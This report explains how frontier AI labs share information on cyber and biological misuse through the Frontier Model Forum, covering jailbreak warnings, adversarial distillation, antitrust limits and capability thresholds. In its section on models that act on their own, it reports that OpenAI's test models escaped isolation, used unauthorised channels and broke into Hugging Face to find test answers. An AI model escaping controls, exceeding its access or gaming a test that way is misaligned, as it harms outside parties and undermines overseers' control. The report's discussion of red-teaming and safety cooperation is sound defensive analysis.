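# How frontier AI labs work together against cyberattack and biological weapons risks

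## The two risks and why rival labs would work on them together

Frontier labs are the companies that develop the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They compete for the same customers and researchers and keep much of their technical work secret, but they share some of what they know about the risks that someone will use a model to carry out a cyberattack or to make a biological weapon. They work together partly through the Frontier Model Forum (the Forum), a non-profit industry body whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, and partly through direct arrangements with each other or with governments.

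Harm that a person causes with a model's help is usually called misuse. A lab's safeguards against misuse are training that makes a model refuse dangerous requests, filters on inputs and outputs, and checks on users. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to give help its safeguards should block.

### What a model could contribute to an attack

To break into a computer system, an intruder needs a weakness in its software, code that takes advantage of the weakness (an exploit), and a way to get from that first foothold to the data or controls they want. Models that read and write code can help with all three. Newer models can also work as agents, running programs and acting on the results instead of only answering questions. An attacker may therefore be able to hand over a whole chain of steps that they could not have carried out themselves.

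A cyberattack happens entirely in software, so a lab can also use software to test whether a model can carry one out. The lab sets up a target on an isolated machine, gives the model the task and checks whether the model got in. For example, the public benchmark ExploitGym gives an agent a known flaw, which the agent must turn into a working exploit that retrieves a secret password. Researchers at UC Berkeley built ExploitGym with collaborators including staff from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, according to Anthropic's summary of its own models' test results (2026).

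In biology, by contrast, a model can explain published science, draft a plan or suggest why an experiment failed, but it cannot supply materials or equipment, and written advice is a poor substitute for practice at the bench. Several people who work on the problem point to Aum Shinrikyo, the cult that released the nerve agent sarin on Tokyo commuter lines in 1995, killing 13 people and injuring thousands. The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence* reports the worry that AI tools could lower the barriers for groups of this kind. Sarin is a chemical weapon, but the worry also applies to biological weapons.

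How far a model lowers them is a question of uplift: how much better people do at a task with the model than with the resources they would otherwise have, usually the internet. To measure it, researchers give one group only the internet and another group the model as well, and compare the results. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025), part of a comparison of seven AI companies, lists just one that had run such a trial on biological weapons. That was Anthropic. Groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a weapon, one group with basic internet resources and the other also with a version of Anthropic's model Claude without safeguards, and the consultancy Deloitte graded the plans against a rubric. The groups were small, and a trial of this design measures how good a plan people can write, which is some way short of whether they could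 carry it out. (Several labs later helped pay for a laboratory trial with novices, which has a section of its own below.)

Even a laboratory trial has to stop well before the event people worry about. Steph Guerra, who leads work on AI and biology at the think tank RAND, told the newspaper that studying whether AI can help someone build a dangerous virus is often neither possible nor advisable for biosafety reasons. Jasper Götting of SecureBio, an organisation that tests models for the labs, said that a jump in cyber ability is easy to detect, whereas the same confidence in biology would typically take "costly and slow wet-lab experiments".

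Knowledge about cyberattacks and biological weapons is dual-use, meaning it serves protection as well as attack. A security team has to find the flaws in its own software before an intruder does, and the research used to make a bioweapon is also used to make vaccines and antidotes. A lab that blocked all of this knowledge would turn away hospitals, drug companies and network defenders. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have therefore adopted trusted access, which gives vetted users abilities that the labs withhold from the public.

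### Where the risk stood in late 2026

Labs describe dangerous ability using capability thresholds, levels at which they have said they will apply stronger safeguards. The names and definitions vary by company.

OpenAI has made the most serious cyber designation so far, rating its model Astra as Critical under its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on severe risks. A model reaches this level if it can find previously unknown flaws in many well-protected, real-world critical systems and develop working exploits of every severity for them without human intervention. It also reaches this level if it can devise and execute a new kind of attack on a hardened target from start to finish, given only a high-level goal. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company could not rule out this level for Astra, which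 was not yet released. By 1 September, OpenAI had designated Astra Critical, and its *Path to Astra* (2026) names Astra as the first model to receive that designation from the company. OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, with its most advanced cyber abilities open only to a small group of testers at first.

The evidence behind the designation is fairly direct. Astra scored 100% on a benchmark of exploit development. OpenAI suspected that some of the material might have been in the model's training data, so it built a second set of 20 more recent flaws. Astra did much better on that set than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and in the process discovered and used two previously unreported flaws. In expert-led tests, it also broke out of a hardened browser and took full control of a hardened operating system. All these results come from OpenAI, and they apply to the model with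 the access that vetted defenders get, not the version that ordinary users have. Still, a company has little reason to exaggerate a finding that obliges it to delay its own product, as OpenAI says this one did.

Anthropic uses two thresholds, each covering both chemical and biological weapons. CB-1 is the point at which a model could significantly help someone with a basic technical background make known weapons. CB-2 concerns novel weapons. In an outside review of an earlier Anthropic decision, MCNAIR describes it as the risk that a well-resourced team could use a model to replace the extremely specialised expertise needed to design and deploy one.

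Anthropic treats Claude Opus 5.5, which it released in September 2026, as CB-1 but not CB-2. It has not shown that the model gives a novice as much help as CB-1 describes. It chose that classification because it found Opus 5.5 about as capable as earlier models that it had "conservatively treated" as CB-1. Anthropic writes in its discussion of Claude Mythos 5.1, released the same month, that it is hard to say with full confidence whether any model passes the CB-1 threshold. Such uncertainty is to be expected, because nobody can run the test that would settle the question.

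The case for not classifying Opus 5.5 as CB-2 rests largely on experts who tried to get useful help from it. They found that the model struggled to produce new ideas, sometimes misrepresented the scientific literature because it relied on abstracts, and made errors that a non-expert would miss. Anthropic concludes that the model cannot replace scarce human expertise. As a precaution, it still restricts access to some dual-use biology in Opus 5.5, but not in Claude Sonnet 5.5 or Claude Haiku 5.5, two less capable models that it also treats as CB-1. Haiku is the company's small, fast model for high-volume work, so the lower threshold no longer covers only the largest and most expensive systems.

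The two companies' labels are not directly comparable, because Critical refers to something OpenAI watched its model do on a computer, while CB-1 refers to a judgement about what people might manage to do in a laboratory. David Relman, a microbiologist at Stanford, told The Irish Times that scientists have not yet reached consensus on how much risk AI poses in biology.

### Misuse and models that act on their own

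A model can also cause harm that no user asked for. OpenAI's account of Astra treats this as a separate route to severe cyber damage. A lab counters misuse by refusing requests and watching user accounts, but to guard against a model that exceeds its instructions, it has to improve the model's training, isolate the machines the model runs on, and monitor the model's reasoning and actions so that it can stop the model in time.

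In July 2026 OpenAI had an incident of the second kind. It was testing several models on ExploitGym, with reduced safeguards and on systems that it had meant to cut off from the internet. The models got around the controls, communicated through unauthorised channels, and broke into Hugging Face, a company whose platform developers use to share models and datasets, to look for answers to the test. Fortune (2026) quotes a Hugging Face employee who helped write the company's analysis as saying the agent "wasn't trying to break things". Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI disclosed its part in it on 21 July. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls the episode a "warning shot" and says that "no human directed" the models' actions.

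No one had misused a model, but the incident encouraged cooperation on cyber risk in general, because a criminal would want to use the same ability that lets a model break into a company by accident. The law firm Holland & Knight writes that the industry took the incident as a wake-up call, and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, cited it in September when he called on labs to slow the development of their most capable models and coordinate on safety standards. In the same week, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, told reporters that his company had been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks. Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026), which carries the Bloomberg report of his remarks, does not name the incident as the reason for the talks, though the timing is consistent with that explanation.

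### Why competitors would cooperate

The simplest argument is that a user whom one lab refuses can try the next. Researchers at the University of Cambridge reported in July 2026 that militants of Boko Haram had used ChatGPT, Claude, Google's Gemini, SpaceXAI's Grok and the Chinese company DeepSeek's tools, and that the use went beyond propaganda into weapons engineering. That does not prove that the militants moved on because a model had turned them down. It does show that a determined group has several models to hand, and in such a case each company sees only its own slice of the activity. OpenAI, for instance, applies stricter limits to accounts that it judges high-risk, but the judgement protects nobody else's model unless OpenAI passes it on. (Two of the five developers on that list, SpaceXAI and DeepSeek, are not members of the Forum.)

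Jailbreaks raise a similar problem. Labs build their models in broadly similar ways, so an input that defeats one model's safeguards may defeat another's, and a lab that hears of it early can test its own model before attackers do. Even the best-defended labs need such warnings. In OpenAI's own tests, Astra refused 91.5% of the disallowed cyber requests that came with a jailbreak, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The filters and monitoring behind Astra would have to catch the rest, about one in twelve. OpenAI also says it is working with industry partners on a common system for rating jailbreaks, which would help a company judge how urgently to act on a rival's report.

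Sharing costs is another reason to work together. Laboratory studies of uplift are slow and expensive, and novices' results with one leading model are a fair guide to how they would do with another of similar ability. Five companies that each paid for the same trial would learn little more than if they jointly funded one good trial, and the joint trial would be larger and give a firmer answer. The argument is weaker for cyber, where a lab can rerun an automated test on every new model at modest expense.

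A failure at one lab would also hurt the others. Relman expects that a single "screw-up" in biology would destroy the public's remaining trust in science, medicine and AI for years.

### What antitrust law allows

Section 1 of the US Sherman Act forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn some agreements between competitors outright, including price fixing and bare limits on output. For others, Holland & Knight explains, they weigh the benefits to competition against the harm. A pact to slow model development could count as a limit on output. Sharing technical warnings is legally much safer. In 2014 the Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) stated that properly designed exchanges of cyber threat information were unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. Lawyers writing on Mondaq note that the statement covered information such as threat signatures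 and defensive measures, not prices, output or strategic plans.

In September 2026 Amodei wrote that some forms of coordination on pace would need government support, possibly "waivers of antitrust restrictions". Lehane saw no need for a waiver to coordinate on safety. Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust division, and Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the division, also saw no need for one, and Kanter added that firms can deliver safe products without coordinating. Lina Khan, a former FTC chair, also thought existing law was sufficient, and the present chair, Andrew Ferguson, said that regulation plus an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging". Much of this disagreement goes away if one separates sharing information from agreeing on pace, because Amodei's request was about pace.

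Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff proposed a narrow antitrust exemption for information about cyber and biological threats, loss of control over AI systems and Chinese attempts to extract data. A source told Bloomberg that the exemption was already part of the annual defence bill, but Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reported only an attempt to add it. Most of the joint work on cyber and biological misuse involves sharing information, research and tests, which enforcers say the law already permits. The following sections cover that work and the other obstacles to it.

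## The Frontier Model Forum's information-sharing agreement

The main standing arrangement for rival labs to warn each other about misuse is an agreement among members of the Frontier Model Forum. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Forum in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. In March 2025 all six companies signed a voluntary agreement to share information about their models' weaknesses and dangerous abilities, and about threats to the models.

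The Forum is a non-profit under section 501(c)(6) of the US tax code, the category for trade associations and chambers of commerce. According to the Forum's *Our mission*, member fees fund its work, and a board of member representatives oversees its executive director, Chris Meserole. It has three tasks: to identify good practice and support standards, to advance research on safety and security, and to help companies share information with each other and with governments, academics and civil society. In the Forum's launch text, *Our purpose*, the founders also promised an advisory board with "a diversity of backgrounds and perspectives". The Forum's current description of its governance mentions only the board of member representatives, who work for the companies whose cooperation the Forum reports on.

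To join the Forum, a company must have a general-purpose model that outperforms every model that has been widely deployed for at least 12 months. A company can meet this requirement without having the best model in the world, because the comparison excludes newer models.

The Forum has a policy against lobbying. When it launched, Mark Fagan, who teaches public policy at Harvard, told Fortune (2023) that any attempt by an organisation to influence policymaking can count as lobbying. Meserole's testimony to a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives in June 2026 shows how hard it can be to separate advice from lobbying. In *The AI Security Landscape*, Meserole (2026) wrote that he would not advocate specific policy measures, but he also advised policymakers to strengthen existing information channels, including the Forum's, rather than create new ones. He asked for clearer guidance on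 what companies may share under antitrust and export control law. He took no position on any bill, so the Forum can reasonably say that he kept to its policy, although its members would benefit if Congress took his advice.

### What the agreement covers

The Forum worked with its members' experts and lawyers for about a year to define the agreement's scope and legal protections. The Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* (2025) describes the scope as narrow, covering major risks to national security and public safety, including chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and advanced cyberattacks. Members may share three kinds of information about these risks.

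Vulnerabilities are weaknesses in a model or its safeguards. They include jailbreaks and data poisoning, in which someone plants material in a model's training data to change its behavior.

Threats are attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model or to manipulate it. A member might name the group behind such an attempt, describe the group's methods, or share technical traces that would help another company recognise it.

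Capabilities of concern are model abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping to develop a weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or acting autonomously. A lab that discovers such an ability in its model can warn the others to test for it in theirs.

The agreement's definition of "threats" covers attacks on models but does not mention attacks that people carry out with a model's help. A lab could presumably share what it knows about someone who uses a jailbreak to get advice on a weapon, because that person is manipulating the model. It is less clear that the lab could share information about someone who got useful help by asking ordinary questions. Members may well interpret the definition broadly, since the agreement allows them to use the information they receive to profile attackers and detect misuse.

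The agreement also limits how recipients may use the information. The Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*, published in May 2026, lists nine permitted uses.

| Permitted use | What the recipient may do |
|---|---|
| Threat detection and security | Improve systems that detect threats, and build up profiles of attackers |
| Safe development of models | Adjust safety training, for instance by generating training examples that close a known gap |
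| Incident response | Prepare procedures and countermeasures for particular threats |
| Model evaluations | Design automated tests and red-teaming exercises, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses |
| Safeguards | Strengthen defences against known methods of attack |
| Safety research | Advance research on AI safety and make independent evaluations possible |
| Safety guidance | Write internal policies and compliance procedures on safety and security |
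| Monitoring and detection | Improve systems that spot unusual behaviour, unauthorised access or possible misuse |
| Vulnerability assessments | Find and fix weaknesses in the recipient's own systems |

Several of these overlap, and they all have the same purpose. A recipient may use a rival's information to make its own models safer and more secure, but not to make them more capable in general or to win customers. This restriction protects the sender's intellectual property. A detailed report of a jailbreak can reveal how a lab's filters work, what the lab tests for and what an unreleased model can do, and no company would give that to a competitor that could use it however it liked. The Forum says it has also set up legal and technical arrangements to keep the exchange confidential and within antitrust law, but it gives few details.

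Safety work and capability work are hard to separate. A set of difficult cyber tasks that one lab uses to check whether a model is dangerous could help another lab train a model to hack better. A rule limiting how shared information may be used depends on the recipient's staff following it, and the sender would struggle to find out if they did not.

The agreement allows members to share information, but the Forum does not describe any requirement that they do so. A lab that finds a serious jailbreak can keep it to itself, and a lab that receives a warning can choose not to act on it.

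### Sharing, reporting and responding

The Forum distinguishes information sharing from incident reporting and incident response, which people often confuse with it. Information sharing is a continuing, usually voluntary exchange in which each side gives and receives information to prevent harm. Incident reporting is a formal notice to a public authority after a specific event, usually because a law or an agreement requires it. Incident response means containing an incident and repairing the damage while events are still unfolding.

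OpenAI's accidental intrusion into Hugging Face in July 2026 illustrates the difference. Stopping the models and securing the affected systems was incident response. Notifying a regulator, if the law required it, would be incident reporting. Telling Google and Anthropic how the models had escaped their test environment, so that the two companies could check their own environments, would be information sharing.

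The Forum's channel is only for sharing information between companies. In slides presented at a US National Institute of Standards and Technology workshop in May 2026, the Forum stated that it "is not involved in mandatory incident reporting". It argues that companies would tell their rivals less about problems if doing so could trigger a duty to tell a regulator. It also argues that a voluntary channel is better suited to near misses and faint warning signs, which are often too minor for a formal report.

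This is a good argument for keeping the two channels separate, but it also suits companies that would rather not report to a regulator at all. It would be weaker if members shared little through the voluntary channel. As of May 2026, the Forum was still exploring how to share information with governments. Meserole says many frontier developers have their own voluntary channels to the US government, including one to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests AI models.

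### An invented example: a jailbreak that works on several models

In this hypothetical example, Lab A, a member of the Forum, is testing its newest model. The lab's staff find a way of phrasing requests that gets the model to answer questions about biological weapons that it should refuse. When they try it on other companies' public models, it also works on one from Lab B, another member, and one from Lab C, which is not a member.

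Lab A may send the jailbreak to the other members as a vulnerability. The Forum's *Progress Update*, from February 2026, says members may share "information and artifacts", so Lab A can presumably send the working prompts as well as a description of them. If the answers show more knowledge than Lab A expected the model to have, Lab A can report that as a capability of concern. If its records show that a customer has already been using the same jailbreak, it can share details of the customer's activity as a threat. Every copy of the dangerous answers is an information hazard, meaning true information whose spread could enable harm, so Lab A could describe how serious the answers were without sending them.

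Lab B and the other members receive the warning. The Forum says it tries to connect the teams who build the technical defences, so the warning should reach engineers who can act on it. Lab C does not receive the warning through this channel, even though its model has the same weakness. Lab A could contact Lab C directly, but the agreement would not protect the two companies.

Lab B may run the prompts on its own models, including unreleased ones. It may train a filter to recognise this kind of request, search its records for customers who have already made such requests, and add the prompts to the tests that every future model has to pass. It may not use the material to train a model that is better at biology. None of the nine permitted uses covers telling potential customers that Lab A's model is unsafe.

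The warning might also never be sent. Lab A might fix its own model first and then neglect to tell anyone. Or an outside researcher might have found the jailbreak and reported it to Lab A through a bug bounty, a programme that pays people who find flaws. OpenAI and Anthropic run such programmes for biological and other weapons-related jailbreaks, under confidentiality agreements. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, write that these agreements do not clearly allow a researcher to tell a second company that its model has the same flaw. Lab B would then depend entirely on Lab A to pass on the warning. Anthropic's newer programme for cyber jailbreaks of its model Claude Fable 5 explicitly lets researchers tell other affected companies, but it does not cover biology.

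If the warning arrives, Lab B still has to decide how urgent it is. Labs have graded jailbreaks on their own scales, and a flaw that one company treats as an emergency may seem minor to another. In mid-2026, Anthropic published an early draft of a common severity scale it had been developing with partners in Project Glasswing, its cyber defence programme. In November the Forum proposed its own scale, which considers how much ability a jailbreak unlocks, how broadly it works and how easy it is to use (Ferreira, 2026, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*). The Forum's first version deals with attempts to get past cybersecurity safeguards, according to Kumari in *Explained*, so it would not settle how Lab B should rate a biological jailbreak.

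### What the members have exchanged

The Forum has publicly described how members use the channel three times, with growing confidence. Its March 2025 announcement mentioned preliminary briefings on several jailbreaks that Anthropic had published and on OpenAI's reports about people who had misused its models. The Forum had helped to notify researchers at the other companies about them. The material came from the companies' own publications, so the briefings showed that members were talking to each other, but not yet that they were sharing confidential information.

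By February 2026 the Forum was reporting more substantial exchanges. Members had shared security vulnerabilities, repositories of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. A repository is more useful than a single example, because a lab can run the whole collection against each new model and see which attacks still work. The Forum had also used the agreement to produce guidance and evaluation datasets for dual-use prompts, which either a legitimate researcher or an attacker might send. A shared dataset would let members see where their models draw the line differently. (The next section deals with the Forum's guidance.)

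In May 2026 the Forum called the first year's results promising and wrote that the shared information had "led to concrete safety and security improvements across member firms". This is its strongest claim for the agreement, and outsiders have almost no way to check it. The Forum did not say how many warnings members had sent, how many of the six had sent any, or how long recipients took to act. It named no model that had become safer, described no flaw that one company had fixed because another had reported it, and cited no outside review.

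The Future of Life Institute wrote in November 2025 that "details on implementation and use are unclear" for Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. The Forum has since clarified part of the implementation by publishing the list of permitted uses and the general types of material that members have exchanged. It remains unclear how much members use the channel. In August 2026, Barton-Cooper and Gleave were still asking them to make strong use of it and to publish how much they use it.

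Some secrecy is unavoidable. A public list of working jailbreaks would help attackers, and a company would be slower to admit its failures to rivals if it expected those failures to become public. These are reasons to withhold the contents of warnings, but publishing totals would reveal very little. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose that an independent clearing house for jailbreak reports should publish figures on how often people find jailbreaks in each model, how severe they are and how long the developer takes to fix them. The Forum could publish similar figures for its own channel without describing any attack. A raw count of warnings would not be enough because, as the Forum rightly warns, too many low-value messages can make the important ones easy to miss. The most informative figure would be the share of serious warnings that led a recipient to change something.

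An independent test in July 2026 offers some indirect evidence. FAR.AI, a non-profit that Gleave runs, attacked four leading models with combinations of more than 60 publicly documented jailbreak techniques, making 1,500 attempts on each. It looked for universal jailbreaks, which it defined as attacks that succeed on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a field such as biology or cybersecurity. According to *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026), it found none for Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and 249 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, for which a working one cost about $278.

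Google co-founded the Forum and had been party to the agreement for 16 months by then. FAR.AI says other developers were already defending against the kinds of attack that worked. Such a large gap between three members would be surprising if the members routinely exchanged warnings and remedies and acted on them.

The test does not prove that the channel failed. Gemini 3.1 Pro was already one of the leading models at the start of 2026, so Google had less time to benefit from the exchange before releasing it. The techniques were also public, so Google could have learned about them without a confidential warning. Google may have known about the weaknesses but decided against stronger filters because they cost money and turn away some legitimate users. The result does suggest that a lab's safeguards can be weak for reasons other than a lack of knowledge, and an agreement that only lets companies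 share information cannot make them act on it.

Only one case of a member finding a flaw in another member's model is well documented. Soon after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in 2026, Amazon found a way around its cyber safeguards. Techzine's *As Fable 5 returns, Anthropic wants to write the frontier AI rulebook* reports that the US government responded by restricting exports of the model, which was unavailable for three weeks. Techzine considered the flaw minor and the response disproportionate, noting that weaker models could find the same security holes. There is no evidence that Amazon shared its discovery through the Forum's channel, so the case cannot be counted as a success for the agreement. It does show that a company can lose the ability to offer its model after a rival finds a flaw in it, which could make labs either keener to hear of such flaws privately or more reluctant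 to admit them.

### The exchange on adversarial distillation

Outsiders know most about the channel's use against companies that copy American models. In April 2026 Bloomberg reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were sharing information through the Forum to detect adversarial distillation. The story, which Hindustan Times ran as *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China*, relies mainly on unnamed sources. OpenAI confirmed that it was taking part. Google, Anthropic and the Forum declined to comment.

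In distillation, a developer trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. The student acquires much of the teacher's ability at a fraction of the cost of building a similar model from scratch. Labs routinely distill their own models into smaller, cheaper versions, and some let customers distill them for purposes that don't compete with the lab. Distillation is adversarial when it violates the terms of use set by the teacher's developer, usually because someone collects a very large number of answers while concealing the purpose. The quality of the copy depends partly on how many answers the copier can gather and how much computing power it has for training.

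The Forum's *Adversarial Distillation*, a brief from February 2026, explains that copying matters for misuse because a student model can learn the teacher model's skills without its safeguards. Some safeguards, such as filters and checks on users, are not part of the teacher model, so training on its answers can't reproduce them. The teacher is also trained to refuse dangerous requests, but a copier who collects useful answers to difficult problems will collect few refusals. The Forum notes that students trained to copy a teacher's coding ability pick up little, if any, of its safety training.

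A student model can learn general skill in scientific reasoning or in writing and running code from a well-protected teacher, even though the teacher will refuse to explain how to make a weapon and so gives the copier no such answer to copy. The student's users can apply that skill to requests the teacher would have refused. If the copier publishes the student as an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, nobody can monitor those users or cut them off.

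Meserole gave Congress two reasons to worry about distillation. Foreign rivals can use it to speed up their own AI development, which would help hackers who work for their governments, and criminals can use copied models once someone has released them openly. He is right that safeguards on the original models protect people less if attackers can easily obtain a copy that has none. But he overstated the problem when he said that any effort to secure American critical infrastructure would be ineffective unless the country also dealt with distillation. A water company that repairs its software is safer whatever model an attacker uses.

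Sharing information helps companies detect copying. A single request for a worked solution to a mathematics problem looks the same whether a student or a copier sends it, and each of the common copying methods also has innocent uses, according to the Forum's brief. Copying shows in the volume and pattern of requests across many accounts, so a copier that spreads its requests over three companies may look unremarkable to each of them. According to the Bloomberg report, the companies want to detect attempts more effectively, identify who is responsible and stop them from succeeding. Cybersecurity firms have long exchanged information about attackers for the same reasons. Neither the companies nor the Forum has said exactly what information they share, or whether sharing it has stopped anyone.

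The companies also have a lot of money at stake. American officials have estimated that unauthorised distillation costs the labs billions of dollars in profit each year, according to one of Bloomberg's sources. Most Chinese labs release open-weight models, which customers can run for less than it costs to rent an American model. City AM's *US AI firms team up to avoid another Deepseek moment* presents the exchange as a defence of the companies' commercial edge, and notes that Pinterest and Airbnb have experimented with Chinese models because they cost less to run.

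All three companies had complained about copying in February, two months before the report. OpenAI told a congressional committee that the Chinese company DeepSeek was trying to "free-ride" on American labs' work. Google said it had seen more attempts to extract its models' abilities. On the day the Forum published its brief, Anthropic accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese labs, Moonshot and MiniMax, of copying Claude.

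The safety argument would deserve serious attention even if the companies had no commercial interest, but the public evidence for it is thin. The labs have not shown how much of the Chinese models' ability comes from distillation. Meserole points out that people have used DeepSeek's models in cyberattacks, which shows that the models are useful to attackers, not that copying made them so. The companies would also want to stop a rival from copying a model that writes advertising just as much as one with knowledge of viruses. Warning other labs about a copier helps protect the sender's own revenue, while warning them about a biological jailbreak takes time and causes the sender some embarrassment, so the exchange is little evidence of how much the companies would share if safety were the only benefit.

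This mixture of motives also complicates the exchange legally. The agreement permits members to use shared information only for safety and security, but a lab that blocks a copier is often blocking a competitor too. If several labs cut off the same company after sharing information about it, they could look as if they had agreed to exclude it from the market. Bloomberg's sources said the companies were sharing only a limited amount because they did not know what antitrust guidance allowed, and Meserole said clearer guidance would be especially valuable on distillation. The exemption that Senators Banks and Schiff later proposed would cover Chinese attempts to extract data.

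More sharing would not solve the whole problem. In *AI Distillation Attacks*, the think tank IAPS argues that the industry's own defences are necessary but insufficient, and that government should also act, including through export controls on the computing power that large-scale copying requires. The Trump administration's 2025 AI Action Plan had already called for a national centre through which AI companies could share information, partly to deal with distillation. The centre would include more companies than the Forum's six members.

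### Companies outside the Forum

In February 2026 the Forum announced plans to pilot information sharing with non-member companies, starting with other frontier developers. There is no public sign that this pilot has begun. In May the Forum called sharing among its members a first step and said it was still "working to expand" it to other companies. In June Meserole told Congress that all the members had joined the agreement and did not mention anyone else joining. The Forum's *Publications*, a dated list of its output, showed no announcement of a pilot as of September. The Forum could be running one in private, although it was quick to publicise the original agreement.

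An exchange with more members would be harder to run than the existing one. The six members spent a year agreeing on legal terms, and a newcomer would have to accept those terms or negotiate its own. The members would also have to trust it with working jailbreaks and details of their defences. They might share these with a small American lab, but they are unlikely to share them with DeepSeek while accusing it of copying their models.

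SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, is the most obvious candidate. In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute found no public evidence that the company systematically shared information about incidents or model failures with others in the industry. SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5 also did worst of the four models in FAR.AI's test. The testers found 448 universal jailbreaks for it, and a working one cost about $58. SpaceXAI therefore probably has more to gain from the members' warnings than the members do.

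## Shared guidance on biological and cyber risk

Labs outside the Forum can read the guidance its members have published together, although they cannot receive the members' warnings. By September 2026 the Forum had published 18 issue briefs and five technical reports, several of them on biological and cyber misuse.

The guidance builds on the members' existing policies. Each of the six has published a frontier AI framework, such as OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), that sets out its capability thresholds, how it will test for them and which safeguards it will then add. The Forum compares these frameworks, discusses them with specialists inside and outside the companies, and writes down what the members agree on and what remains open. Its working groups on biological and cyber risk both aim to develop common approaches to thresholds, according to the Forum's *AI-Bio Workstream* and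 *AI-Cyber Workstream*. Experts review the cyber group's material before publication, because a text about AI and cyberattacks can itself be an information hazard.

### Where the members draw the line

Before a lab can test whether a model is dangerous, it has to decide what counts as dangerous. The Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) compares four kinds of threshold. A compute threshold is based on how much computing power the developer used to train the model, which is easy to measure but a poor guide to what the model can do. A risk threshold sets an unacceptable likelihood or severity of harm. This is closest to what people care about, but nobody can estimate it reliably for an attack that has never happened. With an outcome-based threshold, the lab describes a particular attack and works out how much the model would contribute to it. Capability thresholds, which are based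 on what the model can do, are the most common in the members' frameworks because labs can measure an ability more easily than a risk.

Members' frameworks typically include a version of the same biological threshold. A model crosses it if it significantly helps people with limited scientific training obtain, produce or deploy a biological threat, compared with the other resources available to them. The Forum calls this help "non-expert uplift". Because advice does not give anyone a laboratory or dangerous materials, the Forum says AI labs should treat the threshold mainly as a signal to investigate further or add safeguards.

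The Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) describes a consensus on two cyber thresholds. One is again non-expert uplift, this time meaning that an AI system helps people with little security training carry out a sophisticated attack. The other is autonomy, meaning that an AI system can carry out a whole attack with no human involvement. An autonomous system could attack more targets at once than human attackers can, and do so without a break.

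The members agree less about experts. Several have a biological threshold for skilled people who want to develop a new weapon, but the members fully agree only about low-skilled users. In cyber, the frameworks generally do not discuss skilled, well-funded groups, although the Forum thinks these may be the most capable of causing great harm.

A more basic weakness is that nobody has defined "significant". All the members' biological thresholds use that word or a close substitute, such as "meaningful" or "material". In May 2025 the Forum acknowledged that developers therefore have to rely on their own judgement and that their results are hard to compare. It suggested a consensus on what the word means might be useful. Nine months later it used the same words to make this suggestion about cyber risk.

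### From a threat scenario to a safeguard

The cyber report is the most practical of the documents because a lab could follow it from beginning to end. For example, a lab that has built a model that is very good at writing code could follow the report to find out whether the model has crossed the threshold for non-expert uplift.

The lab begins with a threat scenario. The Forum recommends starting from the worst plausible outcomes, using past attacks such as NotPetya (malware that spread around the world in 2017) as a guide. This lab chooses a small criminal group with little training that wants to shut down a hospital network. It writes down what the group starts with, the stages of the attack and the damage it would do. Then it looks for the bottleneck, the stage where such a group would normally fail for lack of expertise, because a model's help would matter most there.

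The lab now needs tests that match the bottleneck. The Forum lists five tasks to examine: planning an attack, finding a previously unknown flaw, developing complex malware, moving deeper into a system after the first break-in, and attacking a well-defended target autonomously. For each, the lab asks whether the model is significantly better than other resources an attacker could use.

Evaluators can choose from several kinds of test. Capture-the-flag exercises, such as those in ExploitGym, require a model to retrieve a hidden item. They are easy to grade, but the model is told what to find, and the solution may have been in its training data. A cyber range simulates a whole network, which is more realistic, although usually nobody is defending it. Only a controlled trial measures uplift directly, by comparing people who have the model with people who do not.

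Labs have published few such trials for cyber. The Forum's list of published evaluations, which it says is not comprehensive, has dozens of entries, but only two include an uplift study, both from Meta in 2024. The members have agreed on a threshold based on what people can do with a model, but most published tests measure what a model can do alone. A strong score may suggest that novices would benefit, but a novice also has to know what to ask for and recognise when the model is wrong.

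The lab should test the model before adding safeguards, after adding them, and again close to release. In the first round, it gives the model hacking tools and other help to avoid underestimating what the model can do. Labs do this in different ways, which makes their scores hard to compare. They also use different tests, and no public benchmark on the Forum's list has been cited by more than three of the six members. The only benchmark on the list that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have all cited is SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether a model can fix ordinary software bugs.

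Suppose the lab's model solves most of the exercises, gets partway through the simulated network and helps novices a little in a small trial. The Forum recommends weighing all the evidence together, but says it is still unclear which combination of results would show that a model has crossed the threshold, so someone at the lab has to decide. OpenAI likewise relied on expert assessments as well as test results when it concluded that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra.

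If the lab decides the model has crossed the threshold, it adds safeguards aimed at the bottleneck. It could train the model to refuse that kind of help, filter requests and answers, watch accounts for suspicious patterns over time, and release the model to vetted security teams first. It then has to test the safeguards by attacking them, preferably with help from an outside team, and keep checking them after release as attackers adapt. The Forum does not suggest a pass mark for this stage either.

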